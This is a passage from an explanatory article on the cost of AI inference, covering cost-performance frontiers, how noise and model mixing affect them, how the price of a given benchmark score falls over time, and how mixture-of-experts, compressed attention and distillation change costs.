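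A model's price also covers abilities that a benchmark may not test. OpenAI built GPT-5.3 Codex for programming. In the medical consultations, it diagnosed 84.4% of cases correctly but took all the required actions in only 8.7% and passed 3.6%. Its training may have taught it to go straight to an answer, although Fang and colleagues did not test that. GPT-6 Luna ranked eighth on the *InclusionMed* benchmarks that test reasoning and 20th on those that require the model to carry out actions. Such a model can be good value for a buyer who needs reasoning but useless to one who needs it to carry out actions, and an average over both kinds of task hides this difference.

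### Building a frontier

One system dominates another if it has at least as high a pass rate, costs no more, and is strictly better on one of the two. The frontier consists of the systems that no other system dominates. Building it takes two steps:

1. List the systems from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the one with the higher pass rate first.
2. Go down the list and keep each system whose pass rate is higher than that of every system above it.

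The next table applies this to the five models from the medical consultations.

| Model | Cost per task | Consultations passed (of 333) | Best result among cheaper models | On the frontier? | Cost of each extra pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.02 | 25 | none | yes | $0.27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.09 | 63 | 25 | yes | $0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.20 | 96 | 63 | yes | $1.11 |
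| Claude Opus 5 | $0.30 | 98 | 96 | yes | about $17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1.09 | 81 | 98 | no | n/a |

Both Claude models dominate GPT-6 Astra. The last column compares each frontier model with the next cheaper one. Running Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 on all 333 consultations costs about $33 more and gains two passes, or nearly $17 per additional pass. Opus 5 is on the frontier only because no listed system is better on both cost and pass rate, and few buyers would choose it over Opus 5.5 on these numbers.

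The frontier of single systems rises in steps. With a budget of either 10 or 15 cents per consultation, the best pass rate is 18.9%, from Gemini 3.8 Flash. At 20 cents, it rises to 28.8%.

The system with the lowest cost per correct answer is always on the frontier, since any system that dominated it would have a lower cost per correct answer. It is often at the cheap end of the frontier. GPT-5.6 Luna has the lowest figure here, $0.27, but it fails more than nine consultations in ten.

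The result also depends on which models the tester includes. Without the two Claude models, GPT-6 Astra would be on the frontier. A chart that leaves out a strong, cheap model makes the expensive ones look better than they are.

### Mixing two models

A system can be on the frontier and still be a bad choice for someone with many tasks. Suppose that A passes 40% of tasks at $0.10 each, B passes 60% at $1.00 and C passes 45% at $0.70. Neither A nor B dominates C, because A has a lower pass rate and B costs more. But a buyer can send some tasks to A and the rest to B. If a share w of the tasks, chosen at random, goes to B, the averages are

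cost per task = $0.10 + $0.90 × w

pass rate = 40% + 20% × w

If two thirds of the tasks go to B (w = 2/3), the mixture costs $0.70 per task, the same as C, and passes 53%, compared with C's 45%. If only a quarter go to B, the mixture matches C's pass rate at about $0.33 per task, less than half of C's price.

On the chart, mixtures of A and B lie on the straight line between them, and C lies below that line. For a buyer who can mix systems, the frontier is the upper convex hull of the points, the line a string would follow if stretched over the top of them. Along it, each step to a more expensive system gains fewer points per extra dollar than the step before. Going from A to C gains 8 points per dollar and going from C to B gains 50, so C is not on this frontier. All four frontier models in the medical table stay on it, because the steps between them gain 163, 90 and 6 points per dollar.

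Mixing improves only the average. Someone with a single task has to pick one system, and a company that promises every customer the same quality can't send a third of them to the weaker model. Random assignment is also a crude way to mix. A buyer with a reliable checker can instead try A on every task and run B only where A fails, as with the low and high reasoning efforts above. That costs $0.10 + 0.60 × $1.00 = $0.70 or slightly more, about the same as C, and it passes at least 60% of tasks, because a task fails only if both models fail it.

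### How luck gets onto the frontier

Every measured pass rate depends partly on luck. Because the frontier consists of the systems with the highest measured pass rates for their price, it tends to include lucky systems and overstate their pass rates.

Imagine ten models that each have a true pass rate of 50% but different prices. Only the cheapest belongs on the frontier. A tester runs each model once on 100 tasks, so a typical score is about 5 points too high or too low. The second-cheapest model gets onto the measured frontier if it happens to beat the cheapest, which has a probability of about 1/2. The third needs to beat both of the others, with a probability of 1/3, and so on. The expected number of models on the frontier is

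1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9

If ten models at different prices all have a true pass rate of 50% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, only the cheapest belongs on the frontier of pass rate against price. On average, about two more expensive models will also appear there by luck. The best of the ten scores will average about 58%. With 30 models it would average about 60%, so the more models a tester includes, the more the top of the frontier overstates the benefit of paying more.

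In the medical consultations, Opus 5 is on the frontier because it passed 98 cases and Opus 5.5 passed 96. If Opus 5 had failed two more, Opus 5.5 would dominate it. With 333 consultations and a pass rate near 29%, the 95% confidence interval is about 5 points either way, so a difference of two cases is almost no evidence of which model is better.

Smaller tests are even less reliable. In one experiment on 50 of the consultations, Opus 5 passed 34% and GPT-6 Astra 28%. In another experiment on 50, with the same simulated patient and the same grader, Opus 5 passed 24% and Astra 30%. Opus 5's pass rate ranged from 24% to 38% depending on which model played the patient. Grok 4.7 passed 22% with the usual turn limit, 50% with a limit of 45 turns, 38% with 60 and 30% with no limit. A limit of 45 would have put it ahead of the other four models in that experiment, including Opus 5 and Astra, but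 the lower pass rates at higher limits suggest that part of the gain was luck.

Reporting the best of several attempts makes the problem worse, because models with erratic results gain the most. On AutoLab, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.36 over three attempts per task, behind DeepSeek V4 Pro at 0.38. When only the best of the three counted, GPT-5.4 led by 0.53 to 0.51. Xu and colleagues warn that best-attempt scores exaggerate the strength of erratic models. A chart of those scores should also include the cost of all three attempts for each model.

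Testers can measure how much of a frontier is due to chance by drawing a new set of tasks at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and rebuilding the frontier, a thousand times over. A model that is on the frontier in 95% of the redraws belongs there, while one that appears in 50% may be there by chance. Testers can also choose the frontier models using half of the tasks and report their scores on the other half.

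### Comparing whole curves

Two models' inference scaling curves can cross, as in this invented example.

| Spending per task | Model D | Model E |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 40% | 15% |
| $0.30 | 50% | 30% |
| $1 | 55% | 50% |
| $3 | 56% | 65% |
| $10 | 56% | 72% |

One tester runs D at 30 cents and E at $1, finds that both pass 50%, and concludes that D dominates E. Another runs D at $10 and E at $3, finds pass rates of 56% and 65%, and concludes that E dominates D. Both measured correctly, but each tested only one setting per model. Plotting several settings of each model and building the frontier from all of them shows that D is better below a crossing point somewhere between $1 and $3, and E is better above it.

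In July 2026, METR published a note describing the ways to reduce such curves to a single number. Four of them need only the models' own curves, and they give conflicting results for D and E.

| Measure | Model D | Model E | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed spend of $0.30 | 50% | 30% | D |
| Score at a fixed spend of $3 | 56% | 65% | E |
| Score at the plateau | 56% | no plateau by $10 | E, probably |
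| Spend needed for a score of 50% | $0.30 | $1 | D |
| Spend needed for a score of 60% | out of reach | between $1 and $3 | E |
| Returns to spend, from $1 to $10 | 1 point | 22 points | E |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed spend. This is a fair summary if both models' scores level off at a low spend. Here E's score doesn't, so which model wins depends on the spend chosen.

The plateau score measures the most a model can do at any reasonable cost. It is undefined for a model whose score never levels off, and it doesn't account for what the buyer pays to reach the plateau.

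The cost of reaching a fixed score is a useful measure for buyers who know what score they need. If better models simply did the same work for a fraction of the price, the ratio between two models' costs would be the same at every score, and this measure would be enough for everyone. METR doubts that models improve this way, citing the finding by McFadyen and colleagues that newer models improve mainly in the range of tasks they can do and in reliability. The measure is also undefined for a model that can't reach the chosen score.

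Returns to spend are how much a model's score rises with a larger budget, for example in points per tenfold increase. Model D gains 15 points between 10 cents and $1 and only 1 point after that, so no single figure describes its returns. Higher returns also don't mean a higher score, since E gains more than D even in the range where D scores higher.

A buyer who can put a dollar value on a solved task doesn't need to choose among these measures. They can find the spend per task at which each model's net value is highest and compare the results, an approach METR also describes. If a solved task is worth $5, D is best at 30 cents, where its net value is 0.50 × $5 − $0.30 = $2.20 per task, and E is best at $1, where its net value is $1.50. If a solved task is worth $50, D's net value is at most $26.50, while E's reaches $29.50 at $3. The two are equally good when a solved task is worth $20,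 so the buyer should choose D below that value and E above it.

METR also compares models with people. One measure is the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent does at least as well as a person given the same amount. On most current tasks, METR expects agents to do better at small budgets and people to do better at large ones. If the agent does better at every budget, the horizon has no finite value.

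Pass rates can also make large improvements look small near 100%. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% may be worth much more than going from 40% to 45%, and suggests measuring how far the error rate has fallen. The research group Epoch AI estimates that halving the error rate makes a model 2 to 6 times slower. Going from 80% to 95% takes two halvings, from 20% errors to 10% and then to 5%, so the model would take 4 to 36 times as long. If it writes tokens at a steady speed and price, the cost of its output grows by the same factor. Going from 98% to 99% halves the error rate, just as going from 60% to 80% does, but adds only one point instead of 20. A frontier with the pass rate on its vertical axis therefore flattens near 100% even if each halving of the error rate multiplies the cost by the same factor.

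## How the frontier moves over time

A cost-performance frontier describes the models on sale at one moment, and each important release changes it. Over time, any given score becomes much cheaper to reach, but a new record score often costs more than the previous record did.

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 show both trends within ten weeks. The company Artificial Analysis runs models on a group of benchmarks and combines the results into one score, the Intelligence Index. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored six points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the costs below come from *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The last row comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), which puts GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra at about 15%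 of the cost per task.

| Model | Release | Score relative to GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | before September | −6 | $1.99 |
| GPT-6 Astra | early September | 0 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | −5 | $1.05 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | −1 | $0.72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | mid-November | about 0 | about $0.49 |

GPT-6 Astra raised both the score and the cost. Its rates were 2.5 times GPT-5.6 Sol's for every type of token, but a task cost only 1.6 times as much, so it must have used about a third fewer tokens, weighted by price. GPT-6.2 Sol then matched its score at a much lower cost. Its input and output rates are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's and its cached rate is a tenth, so the same token counts would have cost between 10% and 20% as much. The lower rates alone could therefore explain the saving, although the new models also need fewer output tokens on demanding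 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

One pair of models isn't enough to estimate a yearly rate. If costs kept falling as fast as they did between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, they would fall more than 20,000-fold in a year. Costs fall in steps as new models are released, so a useful estimate needs many models over a long period.

### Cheaper inference, more expensive records

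*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) uses an example to explain how record scores can become more expensive while inference becomes cheaper. The cost of a score is the price of a unit of inference times the number of units the score requires. If inference becomes 10 times cheaper but the next record needs 100 times as much of it, that record costs 10 times as much as the last.

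Suppose the record on a benchmark is 60%, at $1 a task. A year later, the same inference costs a tenth as much, so a score of 60% costs 10 cents a task. A new model reaches 70% but needs 100 times as much inference, so each task costs 100 × $0.10 = $10. On a chart of pass rate against cost, the old record has moved left, and the frontier now extends up and to the right to the new one. If the gain had needed only five times as much inference, the new record would have cost 50 cents a task, less than the $1 the old record cost when it was set.

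A better model shifts the whole curve of pass rate against inference cost, so earlier scores become cheaper to reach. Its developer or a tester can then set a record by spending much more on inference, though each additional dollar raises the pass rate by less.

### Measuring the price of a fixed score

Gundlach and colleagues at MIT measured both trends in a paper revised in March 2026. They calculated the cost of running a whole benchmark by multiplying token prices by token counts. They did this for GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME contest. They took the prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis' web pages from April 2024 to November 2025, using the cheapest provider of each model. The token counts came from Epoch AI's benchmark records.

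For each benchmark they fitted the equation

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score). The logit stretches the scale near its ends, so going from 90% to 99% counts as a larger step than going from 50% to 59%. The quantity of interest is β₂, the yearly change in log cost at a fixed score. A β₂ of −1.67, for example, means that cost is multiplied by e^(−1.67), or 0.19, each year, so a given score gets 5.3 times cheaper.

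The main analysis left out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and cost. The table compares these results with those from an analysis of all models, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Benchmark | Yearly fall, main analysis | Data points | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 53 | 3.8× (2.1–6.8) |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 42 | 7.0× (3.7–13.2) |
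| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | 13 | 1.6× (0.4–6.9) |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise their main results as a five- to tenfold fall in cost each year. For the science and mathematics tests, the intervals include only falls in cost. The SWE-bench interval runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise of nearly half, so its 13 data points are too few to show whether the cost of software repair rose or fell.

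The main analysis also tends to make the fall in prices look faster. An overpriced model released late never enters the sample, because an earlier model has already beaten it, but one released early may stay in. The researchers also excluded price rises on old models, reasoning that these mostly happened when cheap providers stopped offering the models. Their faster figure describes a buyer who always switches to the best offer, while the figure for all models is closer to what happened across the market.

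How fast the cost fell also depended on the score. When the researchers grouped models by GPQA score, the cost of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold.

To estimate how much of the fall came from better methods, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, because competition between hosts should keep those prices close to the cost of the hardware. On GPQA, the cost of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware was getting about 1.4 times cheaper a year, which leaves a factor of 3.2 for algorithmic progress, defined broadly to include better training data and new model designs. This result depends on the sample. Across all open-weight models, including those that an earlier model had already beaten, the cost fell only 1.2-fold a year, which is less than the fall in hardware cost alone.

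Over the same period, the cost of the run that set each new record rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. This range is rough because the paper's samples include only seven record-setting models for GPQA and five for each of the other two benchmarks. The increase is consistent with the paper's finding that the cost of running a typical model on these benchmarks stayed flat or rose, even as the cost of reaching a given score fell.

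### Newer estimates

In September 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate based on newer models and five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% each quarter, or about 13-fold a year. The cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year on the mathematics tests and 7- to 10-fold on the games. The article summarises a longer report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which dates the trend from 2023.

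In the leading example, cost fell much faster than average. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. A steady 13-fold fall each year would have reduced the cost about 47-fold over the same time.

The difference arises partly because the cost of reaching a score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that a company can charge a premium while only its model reaches a score, and that competitors and better technology then bring the price down quickly. Someone who needs an ability that models have only just acquired can therefore save a lot by waiting a few months, but would save less if the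 ability had been on sale for two years.

Nils H. Lehr objected in a comment on the article that AI companies sell at a loss, so falling prices may reflect investors' money as well as better technology. If losses stay in the same proportion to costs, they lower prices but don't change how fast prices fall. Growing subsidies could explain part of the trend, but they would have to grow enormously to explain most of a 13-fold fall every year. We can't tell from list prices how large that part is.

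### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI's earlier work found much faster declines. It measured the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a given score, which fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on graduate-level science questions fell 40-fold a year.

Price per token doesn't account for the extra tokens that newer reasoning models write, so it can make the cost of a task seem to fall faster than it does. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason they estimate a slower decline. They also cite the fact that their data start later, leaving out the first years of the market, and cover more models.

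The cost of reaching a given score can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) compares two models that scored about 27% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million at low effort in December 2025. GPT-5.2's tokens cost roughly three times as much, but its run still cost about a third as much as o4-mini's.

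Two other studies tried to measure the whole market, as statistical agencies do for computers. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also weighted models by how many tokens buyers used. Both built hedonic indexes, which estimate the monthly or weekly change in price per token at a fixed level of ability.

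| Source | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Token price of the cheapest model at a given score | about three years to early 2025 | 9× to 900× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a whole benchmark, models not beaten by an earlier one | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5× to 12× |
| Roodman and Bye | Cost of the cheapest way to reach a given score | since 2023 | 13× |
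| *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* | Token price at fixed ability, weighted by use | February 2024 to October 2026 | about 3.3× |
| Zhu | Token list price at fixed ability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | about 1.7× |

Results differ most between studies of the cheapest model and studies of the market. One very cheap release can immediately set a new minimum while barely changing the average list price at that level of ability. Choosing the minimum can't fully explain the difference, because Zhu also followed the cheapest token price among models above a fixed level of ability, and it fell only 1.6-fold a year for models above the January 2025 median and 2.3-fold for those above the top-quarter cutoff. Models at those levels were already on sale when Zhu's study period began, and Roodman and Bye found that older scores get cheaper more slowly. Token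 prices also exclude savings from shorter reasoning, such as those on FrontierMath.

Zhu could not test the 13-fold estimate directly. The index of cost per completed task used token counts that Artificial Analysis measured once, in summer 2026, and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's frontier. Its confidence intervals included both a rise and a fall.

Half of the fall in Zhu's index came in February and September 2025, when several cheap models entered the market. The index did not fall between January and July 2026, so a study that stopped in late 2025 would find a faster yearly decline than one that ran to mid-2026.

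Both market studies found that existing models barely get cheaper. Zhu calculated that individual models' prices fall by only about 7% a year. In the depreciation paper, the prices of existing models, weighted by use, rose by about 11% a year because low introductory prices ended for two popular models. Almost all of the savings therefore go to buyers who switch to a newer model.

All of these estimates rely on benchmark scores, which can overstate the ability of newer models if their training data included the questions. Zhu tested for this on nine of the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models in the study, and six showed patterns consistent with a leak. Removing those six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it cut the estimated fall to about 1.4-fold a year under two of the three statistical methods. Epoch AI warns in its February 2026 article that small models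 trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work. If so, the cheapest model with a given score may be less useful than the expensive model it matched, and the 13-fold figure would overstate the saving for ordinary tasks.

### How much of the progress came from higher spending?

If records keep getting more expensive, some of the progress in scores may reflect bigger budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this share with two more regressions. One measured how fast the logit of the score rose over time. The other did the same while holding the cost of the benchmark fixed:

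logit(score) = α + β × t + γ × log(cost of the benchmark)

If adding cost to the equation lowers β, the decrease is the part of the progress associated with higher spending. The table shows β for each sample.

| Benchmark and sample | Data points | Yearly gain, cost ignored | Yearly gain, cost held fixed | Share associated with spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, models not beaten by an earlier one | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% |
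| GPQA Diamond, all models | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 39% |
| GPQA Diamond, record-setters only | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
| SWE-bench Verified, models not beaten by an earlier one | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% |
| OTIS Mock AIME, models not beaten by an earlier one | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% |

In the top row, a year after a model scored 50%, a new one would score about 79% if spending followed its usual trend and about 66% if spending stayed the same. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that higher inference costs are associated with about half of the progress on GPQA and a much smaller share on the other two benchmarks.

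The result for GPQA holds up fairly well in the two larger samples but disappears among the seven models that set records. Seven models are too few to separate the effects of spending and time, so this is only weak evidence against the conclusion. Still, the "half" describes models along the whole frontier, and the study can't show that the records themselves depended on spending as much. The share for SWE-bench is even less certain, because the difference between 1.10 and 0.89 is smaller than the statistical error in either number.

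Cost is also an imperfect measure of how much inference a model used. Companies charge more for better models, so a gain from better training may come with a higher price and look like a gain from more inference. But if inference becomes five times cheaper, a developer can use five times as much at the same cost, and the regression won't attribute the resulting gain to the extra inference. These errors bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies has the data to say which is larger.

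### Toby Ord's argument and Epoch AI's reply

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that higher inference costs will be a lasting burden on AI progress. Epoch AI summarised his argument and responded to it in a February 2026 article. His argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Developers have relied on it increasingly since OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in 2024.

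Ord claims that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so users must pay for longer answers to get the benefit. He adds that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to raise scores. Training costs can be spread over all users, but inference costs recur with every use, so if progress depends on inference, each improvement brings a permanent cost.

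Longer answers are clearly part of what reinforcement learning adds, but the evidence doesn't show that they are nearly all of it. Epoch AI accepts that models often solve harder tasks by taking more steps. AISI's experiments partly support this, since newer models gained more from larger budgets on several benchmarks, but they also needed fewer output tokens per solved task on most of them. Gundlach and colleagues found that higher spending explained little of the progress on AIME and SWE-bench, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may have raised those scores without directly raising inference costs.

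The claim about inefficiency has weaker support. Ord compared two charts of AIME scores that OpenAI published with o1. Using 100 times more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

The estimated increase in training depends on how one measures the gain. In percentage points, 33 points per hundredfold increase implies that a gain of 60 points would need about 4,300 times as much training. On the logit scale, it would need about 11,000 times as much. Epoch AI's objections are more basic. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes, the charts contain few points, and a better training method can change the slope considerably. In one experiment, a newer method had more than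 twice the slope of an older one, although at a much smaller scale than o1. Ord checked his estimate against later OpenAI models and found it broadly consistent. Neither side has enough data to settle how efficient reinforcement learning is today.

The main disagreement is about whether the cost persists. Ord is right that every use of a model costs money. Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and that Ord's cost analysis used only models that were among the best when they came out. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. The later 13-fold estimate strengthens this reply. Epoch AI notes that the fall may slow, because a model probably needs a minimum size to do general tasks well.

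The two positions apply to different buyers. Someone who wants a particular ability pays a high price only for a while, as Epoch AI argues, but someone who always wants the best model keeps paying more, because by the time one record gets cheap, a more expensive one has replaced it. Ord's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about the newest abilities than about the economic value of AI in general, most of which doesn't require the record score.

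### Longer tasks and harder tasks

Cost per task can rise without a model becoming less efficient, since the tasks may have become longer. The useful comparison is with the cost of a person doing the same work, a point Epoch AI credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The next table compares three invented models with a person who charges $100 an hour.

| Model | Time the task takes a person | Cost of the person | Cost of the model | Model's cost as a share |
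|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 hour | $100 | $2 | 2% |
| New model on longer tasks | 10 hours | $1,000 | $20 | 2% |
| New model on harder tasks of the same length | 1 hour | $100 | $20 | 20% |

Both new models cost ten times as much per task as the old one. The model that does longer tasks is as good value as before, and its cost could keep rising with task length without making it a worse choice than a person. The model that does harder one-hour tasks is much worse value, and if its cost rose another fivefold, it would be as expensive as a person.

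AISI's data suggest that much of the extra cost of long tasks reflects the extra work they involve. In its software and cyber tasks, token use grew roughly in proportion to human working time or more slowly, so the inference cost per hour of human work stayed level or fell. That estimate leaves out failed runs, whose cost may grow with task length.

However, longer tasks can't explain the rising cost of records on GPQA, because every model answers the same questions. If the cost of a record started at 30 cents a question and grew 3- to 18-fold a year, as it did in the data of Gundlach and colleagues, it would take about two to five years to reach the $58 that Erol and colleagues allowed for an expert. Buyers could then hire the expert instead, which limits this kind of growth.

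## How model design changes the cost of a given score

Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress includes gains from both better model designs and better training. Separating the two matters when comparing models that reach the same pass rate at very different costs.

Generating one token takes about two arithmetic operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, turns this into an estimate of the computation behind a correct answer:

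operations per correct answer ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens written ÷ pass rate

A model with 30 billion active parameters that writes 2,000 tokens per attempt and passes half its tasks needs about 240 trillion operations per correct answer. Halving either the active parameters or the tokens halves this figure. The estimate is a lower bound because it leaves out reading the prompt and attention over long texts. Model design mostly affects the number of active parameters and the computation used for attention, while training mostly affects the number of tokens and the pass rate.

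### Mixture of experts

In a dense model, every token uses all the parameters. In a mixture of experts, many of the parameters are divided into separate blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The other experts have to stay in memory because the next token may use them. Computation therefore grows with the number of parameters each token uses, while memory grows with the total number.

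The next table shows how much the two can differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the counts for the DeepSeek models, *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) gives those for the Qwen models, and *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives those for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. The last two columns follow from the counts, assuming 4 bits of memory per parameter. All six models are open-weight.

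| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Operations per token | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 98 billion | 800 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 26 billion | 142 GB |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 6 billion | 12 billion | 63 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 10 billion | 59 GB |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 7 billion | 11 GB |
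| Qwen3.8-27B (dense) | 27 billion | 27 billion | 54 billion | 14 GB |

The dense Qwen3.8-27B needs 4.5 times as many operations per token as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but Flash-Next has almost five times as many parameters in total and needs almost five times as much memory.

Memory costs money because a chip works most efficiently when it handles many requests at once, and each request needs memory for its own text. If the model's parameters fill the chip's memory, the chip can handle few requests at a time and much of its computing power goes unused. This is a likely reason Anyscale charged more for Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture of experts, than for the dense Llama 2 13B.

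Nguyen and Trinh fitted Qwen3.8-Flash-Next onto four Nvidia L4 chips with 24 GB each, where the parameters left room for only 550,000 tokens of text across all the running attempts. They then removed the least useful experts, judging each by how strongly the router chose it and how large its output was. Going from 512 experts per layer to 384 made room for 1.39 million tokens. Going to 296, along with storing part of the cache more compactly and reserving more memory for it, made room for 1.96 million. Choosing which experts to remove based only on how often the router used them reduced accuracy.

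Large mixture-of-experts models also have to send tokens between chips, because no single chip holds all the experts. DeepSeek wrote software that starts computing with some experts while the data for others is still in transit. It reports that this made general use 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than a strong baseline without it. A provider without such software would pay more to run the same model.

### The cost of looking back

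Attention is the step in which a model uses the earlier text to compute the next token. In its plain form, it compares each new token with every token before it. A text of n tokens therefore takes about n²/2 comparisons, and a text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many. The model also keeps a record of every earlier token in memory, and providers store this record when they sell cached tokens.

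*DeepSeek-V4* describes two types of attention that reduce both costs and alternate from layer to layer. Compressed sparse attention merges the records of a few neighbouring tokens into one, scores the merged records for relevance, and uses only the most relevant. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each record and uses all the merged records. Both types of layer also keep uncompressed records of the most recent tokens, which usually matter most.

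If a model hypothetically has a million tokens of earlier text, merging every 4 tokens leaves 250,000 records, of which the model might consult 1,000. Merging every 100 tokens leaves 10,000 records, all of which the model consults. Both take far less work than a million comparisons, although a model that picks 1,000 records still has to score all 250,000. DeepSeek uses low-precision numbers to reduce the computation for this scoring.

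DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per token as the company's previous model, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for the records, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. For V4-Flash, the figures are 10% and 7%. Smaller records should also make it cheaper to store an agent's history between turns.

These savings apply to very long texts and shrink on shorter ones, where attention is a smaller part of the work. The forty-turn agent in the first example reached only 83,000 tokens, and an exam question needs a few thousand. The same design can therefore make a given score much cheaper on a benchmark of long agent runs but only slightly cheaper on GPQA. In 48 of its 64 layers, Qwen3.8-27B uses a different method called linear attention, which replaces the growing record with a summary of fixed size.

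Some design choices save memory but not computation. DeepSeek stores the experts' parameters in 4 bits instead of 8, which halves the space they take, but current chips do the mixed 4-bit and 8-bit arithmetic no faster than 8-bit arithmetic.

### Learning from a larger model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers. It can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which give it much more information than the chosen token alone. The developer pays for this training once, and each answer afterwards costs only what the student costs to run.

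DeepSeek also used distillation to combine specialist models that it had trained separately for areas such as mathematics, programming and agent tasks. It then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities on answers the single model had written. Users get much of the specialists' ability with the computation of one model.

According to *DeepSeek-V4*, V4-Flash does worse than V4-Pro on knowledge questions because it has fewer parameters. It comes close on reasoning tasks when it can think for longer, and it matches V4-Pro on several agent benchmarks but not on the hardest agent tasks. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters and V4-Pro has 49 billion, so V4-Flash can write up to about 3.8 times as many tokens for the same computation, ignoring attention.

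The smaller model, V4-Flash, seems to match V4-Pro on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's *Results*, the July 2026 version of V4-Flash scored 61.4% and the August version of V4-Pro scored 61.3%. V4-Flash needed less computation if it used less than 3.8 times as many tokens as V4-Pro. Epoch AI warns that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, so V4-Flash may not match V4-Pro on ordinary tasks.

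### Dense models at the cheap end

If mixture of experts saves computation, such models should reach a given score at lower cost than dense models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond, using data up to November 2025, by drawing separate cost-performance frontiers for the two kinds of model.

The dense models were the most cost-efficient at the lowest costs, but their error rate levelled off at around 40%. Mixture-of-experts models made up much of the frontier at middle and high costs, and their advantage appeared to grow as the error rate fell.

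Gundlach and colleagues suggest that an expert has to reach a certain size before it is useful, so splitting a small model into experts isn't worthwhile. Routing tokens and balancing the load between experts also add overhead that is hard to make up for at small scale. The models in the table above loosely fit this idea. The smallest mixture of experts, gpt-oss-20b, uses 17% of its parameters for each token, while the four larger ones use 3–5%.

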